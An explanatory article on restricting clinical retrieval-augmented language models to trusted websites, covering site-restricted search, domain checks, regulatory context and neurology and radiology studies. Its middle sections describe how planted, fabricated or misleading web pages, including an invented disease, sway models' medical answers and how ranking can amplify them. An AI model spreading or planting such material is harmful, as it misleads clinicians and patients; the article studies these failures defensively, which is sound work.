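# Restricting clinical language models to trusted websites: site-restricted search, result checks and the cost in coverage

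## How a clinical language model answers from retrieved pages

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one likely fragment after another, using patterns it learned in training from an enormous body of writing. Doctors, nurses and patients now ask such models medical questions, and a model working alone can answer only from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on that text.

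The builders of a system decide where the retrieved text may come from. In open-web retrieval, the search engine may return any page it indexes. Domain restriction limits retrieval to a permitted list of one or more websites. Builders usually choose these from curated sources, meaning medical text that an accountable editor, society or agency selects or reviews.

### Why retrieve at all

An example of a short clinical question is whether long-term antibiotic use helps prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. A 2011 review from the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that large, properly randomised trials were needed to settle this. The 2019 update concluded that long-term antibiotics may lower the risk for children who have already had an infection, but that the benefit may be small and doctors have to weigh it against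 growing antibiotic resistance.

A model trained mostly on older text tends to give the older answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed and tested eight models on them without retrieval. Depending on the model, 32% to 41% of the answers matched the outdated verdict. Some of those matches are probably ordinary mistakes, since the models had only three verdicts to choose from (supported, refuted, not enough information) and a wrong guess will often match the old one. But most of the newer verdicts predate 2023, when the models' training data ends, so the models could have learned them. Frequency may be part of the explanation. In the openly published training data of the model OLMo 2, older reviews appear more often than recent ones because they have had longer to spread across the web, and a later training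 run doesn't by itself correct that imbalance.

The other reason to retrieve is that readers can check the answer. An answer from training alone comes from no particular page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a RAG system can refer explicitly to its source documents, so a doctor who doubts the answer about antibiotics can open the review.

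### One question, step by step

He and colleagues divide a biomedical RAG system into a knowledge source, a retriever, a re-ranker and a language model. In their notation, the retriever takes a question *q* and a knowledge source *K* and returns documents *D* = *R*(*q*, *K*) from *K*. The re-ranker sorts these by relevance and passes on a selection of them, *D′* = *S*(*q*, *D*). The model then writes its response, *G*(*q*, *D′*). Domain restriction shrinks *K* or, if it acts later, removes documents from *D*, so nothing outside the permitted sites can reach the model through retrieval. The restriction doesn't change *G*, which still reflects what the model learned in training.

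For the antibiotics question, suppose the builders permit one site, a publisher of medical reviews with the made-up domain `example.org`. A system that searches live would go through something like this:

1. A clinician types the question.
2. The software, often with a language model's help, boils it down to a search query such as "long-term antibiotics recurrent urinary infection children" and adds `site:example.org`. The addition makes it a site-restricted query, which asks the search engine for pages from one website only.
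3. The search engine sends back a list of results. Each has a title, an address and perhaps a line or two of text. None of them is the page itself.
4. The software picks the most promising addresses and fetches those pages.
5. It cuts each page into passages, scores every passage against the question and keeps the best few. Some systems score by shared words. Others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compare the lists.
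6. The model receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. If all goes well, it writes that long-term antibiotics may help a little, mentions resistance, and cites the 2019 review.

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support all of its claims. If the passages do not address the question, the system should abstain by stating that it cannot answer from the evidence it has.

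### What retrieval cannot guarantee

Step 6 can fail even when the first five steps succeed. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models without a search step. For each of 1,709 revisions, they gave 14 models a prior guideline recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked what the recommendation should now be. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised that the guidance had changed in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%. The smaller model that the team studied most closely typically failed by dropping a qualifier or by giving the wrong strength of recommendation or the wrong group of patients. Another language model did most of the grading, but two clinicians who reviewed 300 of the smaller model's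 answers also found a large gap. The test was harsher than some real systems because the input included both the old recommendation and the new one. However, a search of a site that keeps its old guidelines online could easily return both.

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found very little overall benefit from retrieval. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four collections, and retrieval usually changed scores by one or two points. For the small Llama 3.1 model, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 82.8% to 80.9% even with the best collection. The clearest gain came on questions that experts had written from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, when the model could search PubMed abstracts. This fits the idea that retrieval helps when the collection matches the questions.

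In most settings, answers based on expert collections scored within two points of answers based on lay ones, such as Yahoo Answers. This result is limited evidence, because the main score for open-ended questions measured how much wording an answer shared with a reference answer, and an answer containing a dangerous dose can share nearly all of that wording. The models were also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that restricting a model to better sources will improve its answers.

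### Fixed collections, live search and the open web

The knowledge source can be a fixed local collection, which the builders assemble in advance and store on their own machines. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), a system for clinical diagnosis, uses a collection of 29.65 million passages from PubMed abstracts, the clinical reference StatPearls and 18 textbooks. The model may search it up to three times per case and gets three passages each time. The builders know exactly what the collection contains, but its PubMed updates stop at July 30, 2026, so the system can't retrieve later papers until someone rebuilds the collection. A fixed collection can also be small enough to fit on a portable device. *MAM-AI* (2026), a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, runs on the device itself.

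In live search of one website, the software reads the site's current pages when the question arrives, as *RadioRAG* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2025) did with the radiology reference Radiopaedia. Corrections by the site's editors take effect at once, but the system depends on a server and search engine that someone else runs. A single source can also be large. *MedSEBA* (2025), for example, bases its answers solely on studies from PubMed.

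Open-web retrieval does not limit which sites are searched. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a tool that gives a model up-to-date information from the internet and returns answers with citations. However, one of the search modes OpenAI offers for its agents uses saved web content instead of the live internet. Developers who chose web search to get current guidelines need to know which mode is on.

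### What a web address tells the software

Website restrictions allow or block pages based on their addresses. A web address, or URL, identifies one resource on the internet, usually a page. MDN's *What is a URL?*, from Mozilla's developer documentation, compares a URL to a postal address in which the domain name is the town and the path is the building.

In the web address `reviews.example.org/children/urinary-infection`, everything before the first single slash is the hostname, which identifies the server. The rest is the path, which identifies the page on that server. (A browser puts a scheme in front, normally "https", which names the method of transfer.) The parts of a hostname run from narrow to broad, left to right. `org` is a top-level domain, which many organisations share. `example.org` is the registrable domain, the part that one owner registers and controls. `reviews` marks a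 subdomain, a section that the owner has set up within `example.org`.

The registrable domain sometimes has more than two pieces. It has three in `example.org.au`, according to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, because people register names under the suffix `org.au`. `github.io` is also such a suffix, and each name in front of it belongs to a different owner. A permitted list that included `github.io` would let in all of those owners' sites, which is one reason comparing addresses takes careful rules.

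### Four places to set the limit

Builders can restrict sources at four points in the pipeline, and these differ a great deal in how firmly they hold.

| Point of restriction | Example | What carries it out | Enforced or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the index | Loading only chosen documents into a local collection | The builders' own code | Enforced |
| What the query asks for | `site:example.org`, or a vendor's domain setting | The search engine | Requested |
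| Which results the software keeps | A domain check, which tests whether each returned address belongs to a permitted website | The builders' own code | Enforced |
| What the prompt tells the model | "Answer only from the passages below" | The model | Requested |

The vendor's setting is the hardest of these to classify because, although code presumably enforces it, the builders of a clinical system cannot inspect that code. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 domains for a search, and Anthropic offers a matching option described as "Only include results from these domains." One developer reported on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or about 6%. This single report concerns a list of blocked sites, so it does not show how often sites outside a permitted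 list get through, but it is reason enough to check the domain of every result.

Prompts are weaker still, because a model may not follow them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, told 14 models to back each clinical claim with a quotation copied word for word from a guideline, then used code to compare every quotation with the source. Under the same instruction, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. They write that "an instruction is not a guarantee", and this also applies to instructions about sources. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo: Guide-RAG*, compared sources for answering questions about long COVID. One of their set-ups was a general web search with an instruction to retrieve only peer-reviewed medical publications. Such an instruction may steer the search well most of the time, but it doesn't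 block other sources.

Even the enforced limits control only what enters the model's input. A system with a perfect domain check can still produce a sentence that comes from the model's training rather than from any of the retrieved passages.

### Permitted, correct and relevant

An answer drawn from a trusted site can still be wrong. Coming from a permitted site, being correct, and answering the question asked are three separate properties of a retrieved page, and a page can have any of them without the others.

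Cochrane's 2011 review of antibiotics for children comes from an excellent source and addresses the right question, but its conclusion is out of date. A domain check would accept the review. A check that the answer matches the page would also accept an answer based on it, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, an outdated source can fully support a claim. A hospital's guideline on the same infections might be current and directly relevant, but the restriction excludes it if the hospital's site is not on the permitted list. Such exclusions lower a system's coverage, the share of users' questions whose answer can be found in the permitted sources.

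Failures of relevance are harder to notice. In an audit of *MAM-AI*, the fixed collection held something relevant for 96.5% of a set of queries from Kenya, or 89.4% by a stricter standard. For one query, though, the search retrieved a source's definition of the condition and a study exercise, but missed the management advice in the same source. The answer was vague, although nothing was wrong with the source or, as far as anyone can tell, with the definition. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues likewise found relevant articles for only 58 of 80 questions in their main test, although every article came from the same well-regarded site.

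A page about the wrong disease can do more harm than a vague one. In the long COVID comparison, the system that searched PubMed recommended exercise training, based on a review article that carried over treatments from other diseases. DiGiacomo and colleagues point out that long COVID experts explicitly caution against this, because standard exercise programmes may make symptoms worse. Checking the page's address could not have caught the error, because the article was in PubMed, where the system was supposed to search. To catch it, a clinician or another model would have had to compare the passage with the question and know something about how the diseases in the review differ from long COVID.

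## Deciding whether to restrict retrieval to trusted sites

Restricting retrieval to a list of permitted sites reduces a system's coverage. Builders hope it will also keep unreliable pages, including those planted by sellers or pranksters, out of the model's input, give clinicians sources they can check, and produce the same answer when a question is repeated. The evidence for these benefits is uneven. Experiments show clearly that a bad page can ruin a medical answer, but there is much less evidence about how often an ordinary search returns one.

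### What one bad page does

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health, such as whether duct tape gets rid of warts. Human assessors had already sorted real web pages on each question into helpful ones, which were correct and credible, and harmful ones, which contradicted the medical consensus. The team gave the models each question with a single page, and another language model judged whether the answer reached the correct conclusion. They also tested pages that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

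These are the shares of correct answers from GPT-5, the newest of the six models:

| Page given to GPT-5 | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Fabricated | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The figures without a page are rough because they rest on one answer per question, but the drop on general health questions is far too large to be noise. With a harmful page, the six models scored between 34% and 43%. GPT-5 scored highest, which was still slightly worse than a coin toss, so a stronger model gave little protection here. To some extent this is by design, since builders of RAG systems want the model to follow the page rather than its own memory.

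The models' answers to the COVID-19 questions held up much better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily to resist pandemic misinformation than false claims about everyday remedies. If so, people building clinical tools on these models can't count on the same protection for less publicised subjects.

Real systems retrieve several pages at once, and one good page only partly offsets a bad one. On general health questions worded to lean towards the right answer ("I've heard that this works. I don't believe that. Right?", for a treatment that doesn't work), GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% with no page and 1.7% with a fabricated one. Adding a helpful page to the fabricated one raised the score only to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the pages. The balance of evidence mattered more. The model often scored 100% with eight helpful passages and two bad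 ones, but about 4% with eight fabricated passages and two helpful ones.

A system can tolerate a few bad passages as long as the good ones clearly outnumber them. This supports ranking trusted sites higher instead of excluding all others. But ranking can also favor misleading pages. When a standard ranking program chose the ten passages, more than 90% came from pages that a language model had written or altered to mislead. Such pages already made up nearly 80% of the collection, far more than on the real web, but the program still raised their share.

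### How often a search finds such pages

Amirshahi and colleagues gave the models the pages directly, so their results don't show how often a search engine would have found those pages. *SafeSearch* (2025) comes closer to normal use. It compared GPT-5-mini's answers with and without Google Search on 1,000 yes-or-no health questions that the model itself had written. A manual review found that in most instances search had made the model more likely to accept a risky treatment, often because the search had retrieved unreliable pages such as personal blogs. The comparison recorded only whether the model said yes or no and didn't check the answers against a medical reference, so it doesn't give an error rate.

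*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats credible-looking but false material that is already online as an "ambient" risk for any program that does research on the open web, even when nobody is attacking the system.

Other evidence is more favorable to open-web retrieval. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that popular assistants mostly cited highly credible sources, and that Perplexity's were the most credible. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that models tend to cite sites that rank higher than the typical search result on Tranco, a list that orders websites by popularity. But a commercial health portal can easily be more popular than a neurology society's website, so this is weak evidence that models select medically authoritative sites.

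### Planted pages

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would treat it as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024. At least one preprint stated outright that the whole paper was made up, and the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all treating the condition as real.

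A permitted list without blogs and preprint servers would have kept those four documents out of a system's search results. It would not have removed what the models had already learned in training, and the chatbots could have picked up the condition from either search or training. Even a list of peer-reviewed journals might not have been completely safe, because some scientists later cited the fake preprints.

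Companies with something to sell have a stronger motive to plant pages. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how readily models with a search tool endorse claims planted on the web, including claims for health products. It counts an answer that suggests the product as an endorsement even if the answer adds "discuss with your doctor first". That seems right, since the reader has still received the recommendation.

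A domain check looks only at a page's address, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. A model left to judge which pages look reliable could be misled, because a false claim can sound just as clinical as a true one. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues put 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. They found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones when both were written in familiar clinical language.

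Restricting retrieval to trusted sites would still let through outdated pages on those sites, like Cochrane's 2011 review. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem within PubMed in *Contradictions in Context*. They turned headings from Australian consumer medicine leaflets into questions and retrieved abstracts from different years, to see how models handled evidence that had since changed. They concluded that systems need to filter out contradictory evidence as well as choose abstracts by their similarity to the question.

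### Answers a clinician can check

In the United States, the legal status of medical software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains which software is not a device. The document is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding statute.

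Under that statute, software falls outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device.

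The FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from "well-understood and accepted sources". These include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, and textbooks and reference works from accredited institutions, government agencies and professional organisations. In one of the FDA's examples, software turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a diagnosis based on guidelines, and the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. If nobody could trace the software's information to accepted sources, the agency would still oversee it as a device.

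The FDA also recommends that the software or its labelling identify the sources, for instance by giving the date or version of a guideline. It asks developers of drug information software to keep the material up to date and show where it came from.

Clinicians can also open the pages that an open-web system cites, so checking sources doesn't require a list of permitted sites. But a builder who has to show that every source is accepted will find this much easier with two guideline sites than with whatever a search engine returns that day.

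The FDA also asks for more than good sources. A clinician needs to see how the software applied a guideline to the patient and which facts about the patient were missing. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its output. The agency adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A tool for emergency departments would therefore gain little legal advantage from restricting its sources. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many other health care settings.

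European regulators have also valued traceable sources. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prof. Valmed, the first LLM-based RAG system to obtain Europe's CE mark, earned it by linking transparently to its evidence.

### A direct test in neurology

The main purpose of that paper was to measure how a restriction affects answers. Masanneck and colleagues used 130 questions based on 13 recent guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), half of them factual and half about short patient cases. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) had used the same questions earlier, in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*.

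The new test covered three models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. The basic one, Sonar, ran on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Sonar-Pro ran on the same model but could take in more source text at once. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering. On March 18, 2025, each model answered every question four times on the open web and four times with Perplexity's domain setting limiting it to aan.com and neurology.org, which carries the academy's journals.

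For comparison, the team also asked OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature, each question four times. It returned the same answers each time, probably from stored copies, so the four runs provide little more information than one.

This produced 3,640 answers. Two physicians with a background in neurology rated each one without knowing which system had written it, and a third, senior neurologist settled disagreements. They rated an answer "correct" if its recommendation was right, even if the reasoning had small slips. They rated it "inaccurate" if it had gaps or errors that could cause misunderstanding, and "wrong" if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful. The first two raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

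| System | Correct, open web | Correct, restricted | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.9 |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | n/a | 82.5% | n/a |

All three models improved with restricted retrieval, and the weakest improved most. Restricted Sonar performed almost as well as Sonar-Pro on the open web, so for these questions restricting Sonar's searches helped nearly as much as switching to Sonar-Pro. The relative gains were more similar across models, since the restriction removed between 39% and 45% of each model's answers that fell short of correct.

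The two best restricted systems also scored slightly higher than the best system in the group's earlier test, a version of GPT-4o that could retrieve only from the relevant guidelines. A live search of two websites did about as well as a purpose-built collection.

The results for wrong answers are less encouraging. On the open web, 61 of Sonar's 520 answers (11.7%) were wrong. Masanneck and colleagues write that the restriction cut this rate by a third, which would leave about 8%, but their average scores imply a somewhat larger fall, to between 6% and 7%. The restriction hardly changed the rate of wrong answers in the two stronger models.

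Raters gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an inaccurate one and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score equals one plus the correct share minus the wrong share. For both stronger models the average rose by 0.08, almost entirely because more answers were correct. The restriction mostly turned incomplete or slightly faulty answers into correct ones. That is useful, but builders who want a restriction to prevent dangerous answers should know that in these models it barely reduced wrong answers, the category that included the dangerous ones.

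Answers also became more consistent, although the size of this effect is harder to determine. The rating changed between runs on 39 of 120 questions (32.5%) for Sonar on the open web and on 16 of 120 (13.3%) for restricted Sonar-Pro. The paper uses 120 here, although the set had 130 questions. Because the two systems differ in both model and restriction, comparing them can't show the effect of restriction alone. Masanneck and colleagues state that restriction halved the variation, most strikingly in Sonar. A plausible reason is that a search of two sites has fewer pages to choose from, so repeated searches find much the same ones.

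Every Perplexity model did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the restriction. To answer a case, a model has to find the right guideline and then work out which recommendations fit the patient.

### Which sources went with better answers

A separate investigator classified every cited source as professional (journals, official guidelines and pages from professional societies) or nonprofessional (news sites, blogs and general health portals). Masanneck and colleagues then calculated odds ratios to compare the odds of a higher rating with and without a given type of source, where a ratio of 1 means no difference.

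When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, the odds of a higher rating were half as high (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.66). When it cited an AAN source, the odds were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.18, interval 1.64 to 2.89). Halving the odds turns, for example, a 60% chance into a 43% chance.

For Sonar-Pro, only AAN sources had a statistically significant link with the rating. The odds ratio was 6.85, much larger than Sonar's, so the link didn't weaken steadily across the models. If nearly all of Sonar-Pro's answers cited an AAN source, the estimate would depend on the few that didn't, which could explain its size. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither type of source had a significant link with the rating.

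These ratios don't show that a blog made an answer worse. A search on an obscure question could return blogs, and the question could also be hard for the model to answer, so the blog would appear to have lowered the rating. The calculation included only the two types of source and didn't adjust for how hard each question was. The experiments with harmful pages are better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the page and kept the question the same.

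Sources probably still mattered to the strongest model, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. It gained as much from the restriction as Sonar-Pro did, which would be odd if it could handle any mixture of pages equally well. The labels were probably too coarse to show the effect of sources, because an answer with one AAN source and five others got the same AAN label as an answer with six AAN sources. A link can also fail to reach significance because there are too few answers of one kind to compare.

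### Whether the gain would carry over

The biggest reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the questions from AAN guidelines, which the two permitted sites publish, so the sites were bound to cover nearly all of them. A neurologist on a ward will also ask about drug supply, a colleague's rare case or a disease on which the AAN has no guideline, and a system limited to these two sites may find nothing. The 8 to 18 points are the gain from restriction when the answer is on a permitted site, and do not include the loss when it is elsewhere.

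The scoring also favored the academy's guidelines, because the answer key came from them. A model that found a sound European guideline with different advice could have lost points for following it. Some of the gain may therefore reflect agreement with the academy rather than better medical advice.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but give reasons to think it was not the main cause. They had partly paraphrased the questions, and no system came close to a perfect score. OpenEvidence also performed similarly with a much broader index, so they infer that authoritative sources in general were responsible.

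OpenEvidence's result is weak evidence about whether authoritative sources are enough by themselves to improve performance. Its score of 82.5% was closer to those of the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web (79.8% and 81.2%) than to those of the same models under restriction (87.7% and 89.0%). If authoritative sources were enough, one would expect OpenEvidence to do clearly better than open-web search. But it may use a weaker or stronger language model than Perplexity does, so the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers propose a better test: asking the same AAN questions while permitting only European neurology guidelines. If most of the gain remained, the authority of the sources would be the more likely explanation.

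Perplexity's assistant cited the most credible sources in the comparison of chat assistants, so a system that starts with worse pages might gain more from a restriction. But that comparison covered the consumer product, and the neurology study used Perplexity's version for software developers, which may search differently.

The models are also old. The researchers queried all three in March 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The two stronger models gained less than the weakest, but they gained the same amount as each other, so the gains may not shrink to zero as models improve. GPT-5 also followed harmful pages nearly as readily as weaker models did. Later comparisons of OpenEvidence with newer general models provide more direct evidence of whether the gains persist.

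### When a restriction is worth its cost

The case for restriction is strongest in a field like the one Masanneck and colleagues tested, where a professional society publishes clear guidelines and most questions fall within them. They expect the gain to vary between specialties with the quality and availability of guidelines. A hospital that runs a small, cheap model also has more to gain than one that can afford the best. Developers have more to gain if their users or regulators will want to see the source of every recommendation.

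For a general practice assistant, which might get a question about a rash and then one about travel vaccines, a list of two sites would be far too short. A longer list would restore coverage, but someone would have to vet every site on it. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a two-stage system for future work. A program would first pick the permitted sites for each question based on the specialty, the type of question and perhaps who is asking. A language model would then answer from those sites alone. If the program misclassifies a neurological problem as a psychiatric one, however, the model will search excellent sources that don't contain the answer.

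## A complete example: answering radiology questions from Radiopaedia alone

Radiopaedia is a free online reference for radiologists, with articles on diseases and how they look in scans. Two research systems answer questions by searching only this site. RadioRAG, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran in April 2024 and published in 2025, searches once per question and gives the model three passages. Its successor, RaR (radiology Retrieval and Reasoning), searches repeatedly and gives the model a written report. Wind, Sopa and colleagues described RaR in an August 2025 preprint, *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, and in the journal version that December, *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh designed both studies, and the RaR study reuses the questions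 from the RadioRAG study.

### Why one website

Wind and colleagues chose Radiopaedia because its content is peer-reviewed, anyone can read it, and they could get explicit permission to use it for research. Many other authoritative databases are closed to the public, lack consistent peer review, or would have required agreements that the team couldn't arrange.

RadioRAG collects up to 25 articles for each question, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues warn that many simultaneous users could overload Radiopaedia. They advise anyone deploying such a system to reach an agreement with the source website first.

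None of these reasons concerns coverage. Both teams list their reliance on one source as a limitation, and Wind and colleagues add that Radiopaedia may not cover all radiological knowledge.

### RadioRAG: one search, three passages

One of RadioRAG's test questions describes a six-year-old boy with fever, weight loss, constipation and a large mass in his liver. The system handles it as follows:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo extracts up to five key phrases, here "fever", "weight loss", "constipation", "ultrasound-guided biopsy" and "liver mass".
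2. The software searches Radiopaedia for each phrase and takes the five most relevant articles each time.
3. It cuts the articles into pieces of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighbouring pieces share 200 tokens, which makes it less likely that a cut will separate a finding from its explanation.
4. An OpenAI program converts the pieces and the full question into lists of numbers, and the software keeps the three pieces closest to the question in meaning.
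5. The model under test receives the question and these pieces, with an instruction to answer from them in one sentence or admit that it doesn't know.

Only "liver mass" narrows the search much, but the software still found Radiopaedia's article on undifferentiated embryonal sarcoma of the liver, the correct diagnosis. GPT-3.5-turbo had answered hepatoblastoma, a different liver tumour, without retrieval, but it answered correctly when given the article.

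Retrieval could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For a question about a breast tumour, GPT-3.5-turbo without retrieval named a desmoid tumour, which is another name for the correct diagnosis, fibromatosis. When RadioRAG gave it material from articles on breast MRI and inflammatory breast cancer, the model answered phyllodes tumour instead.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues built 80 of their questions from published cases of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Each question gives a patient's history and a written description of the images, but not the images themselves or a list of possible diagnoses. Because the models' training data might include those cases, a radiologist wrote 24 more questions that were not online. Neither set came from Radiopaedia, so this is a harder test of the permitted source than the neurology test, whose questions came from guidelines on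 the permitted sites.

All six models are several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. On the 80 RSNA questions, two models improved by a statistically significant amount, GPT-3.5-turbo from 66% to 74% and Mixtral-8x7B from 65% to 76%. GPT-4 moved from 78% to 79%, and Mistral-7B stayed at 55%. All six improved on the 24 new questions, where Mistral-7B went from 11 right answers to 17, but a set that small gives only a rough estimate.

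GPT-4 correctly answered 53 of the 58 RSNA questions for which the search found relevant material, and 10 of the other 22. Missing evidence probably explains part of this gap, but questions with no good match on Radiopaedia may also concern rarer diseases, which would be harder for the model anyway.

### RaR: a search for each possible diagnosis

For the second study, Wind and colleagues turned all 104 questions into multiple choice with four options each, and RaR's search depends on these options. GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models, drafted the wrong options, and a radiologist checked them.

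One question concerns a patient with a mass in the left atrium of the heart. The options are cardiac myxoma, papillary fibroelastoma, rhabdomyosarcoma and a blood clot. RaR proceeds like this:

1. The model Mistral Large condenses the question into a line of clinical keywords and drops phrases such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?"
2. A supervisor module, which is a language model with instructions to plan the work, assigns each of the four diagnoses to its own research module.
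3. Each research module searches for its diagnosis by name, then for the name together with the patient's findings. If the results are poor, it simplifies the query or tries synonyms. After four failed attempts it records that it could not find enough evidence.
4. The module writes a section on its diagnosis, with the evidence for and against and links to the Radiopaedia pages.
5. The supervisor adds an introduction and a neutral conclusion, and checks that the report is complete.
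6. The model under test receives the question, the options and the report, and chooses an option.

The searches run through SearXNG, a program that forwards queries to other search engines. The software restricts each query to Radiopaedia and checks the address of every result.

The note about failed attempts is useful because, without it, a reader of the report couldn't tell whether a short section on papillary fibroelastoma meant that the evidence was against that diagnosis or that Radiopaedia had little on it.

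RaR does better than RadioRAG on the breast tumour. Because "breast fibromatosis" was one of the options, a research module looked it up by name and found Radiopaedia's article on it, and GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly. But a clinician with a puzzling scan can't supply four diagnoses that are certain to include the right one. Wind and colleagues say they used multiple choice only to make scoring reproducible and intend RaR for open-ended questions. For those, a model would first have to propose possible diagnoses. If it left out the right one, no module would search for it by name, and the tests don't show how often this would happen.

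It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from Radiopaedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the planning and wrote the reports, so the models under test did none of the research. They all read the same reports, which makes the comparison fair, but a weak model could have benefited from how GPT-4o-mini sorted the evidence as well as from the evidence itself. Reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote from memory would have made a good control, but the study didn't include any.

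### Which models gained

Wind and colleagues tested 25 models in July and August 2025. On average, the models answered 67% of the 104 questions correctly without retrieval, 69% with RadioRAG's single-step method and 75% with RaR. All three differences between these conditions were statistically significant across the whole group.

Every model did better with RaR than without retrieval except DeepSeek-R1, which answered two fewer questions correctly. Individually, only the gains for Ministral-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B were statistically significant, because 104 questions are too few to confirm a gain of seven or eight points in a single model.

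The gains depended on the size of the model. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. These are the average scores by group:

| Group | Models | No retrieval | Single-step retrieval | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 7 | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| Mid-sized | 7 | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Large (probably over 200 billion) | 6 | 81% | 81% | 84% |
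| Trained further on medical text | 4 | 67% | 67% | 75% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that very large models gain little because they already know most of what the search would find. That is plausible, especially since the models' training data may well have included an open site like Radiopaedia. But the gains varied widely. With the search, DeepSeek-V3 answered ten more questions correctly and GPT-5 seven more, which gave GPT-5 the best score in the study, 92 of 104. The other four large models gained two questions at most or got slightly worse. With only six models in the group, the lack of a statistically significant gain is weak evidence that there was none.

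Medical training did not replace retrieval. Google's MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma-3-27B, scored 71% by itself, while the ordinary Gemma scored 76% with RaR's reports. MedGemma scored 81% with the same reports, so combining medical training with retrieval worked better than either alone.

Mistral Large also reached 81% with RaR, about what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored without retrieval. A hospital could therefore run a smaller model on its own machines and get close to the accuracy of a much larger one. To keep patient details on site, it would also have to replace GPT-4o-mini, because the tested version of RaR sends the question to OpenAI for the research.

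### A second set of questions

The team repeated the test on 65 board-examination questions from the Technical University of Munich, each with five options. Average accuracy rose from 81% without retrieval to 88% with RaR. Small models gained almost 15 points. Mid-sized models gained about 5 points and medically trained models about 6, but neither gain was statistically significant. The large models' accuracy didn't change.

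These questions were easier, so the better models had little room to improve. As in the main test, retrieval from Radiopaedia helped small models most and large models least.

### A radiologist with the same reports

Wind and colleagues also gave the 104 questions to a radiologist with seven years of experience, who answered 53 correctly (51%) without help. With RaR's reports, the radiologist answered 71 correctly (68%), a statistically significant gain. On the Munich questions, the radiologist's score rose from 74% to 85%, though this gain could be due to chance.

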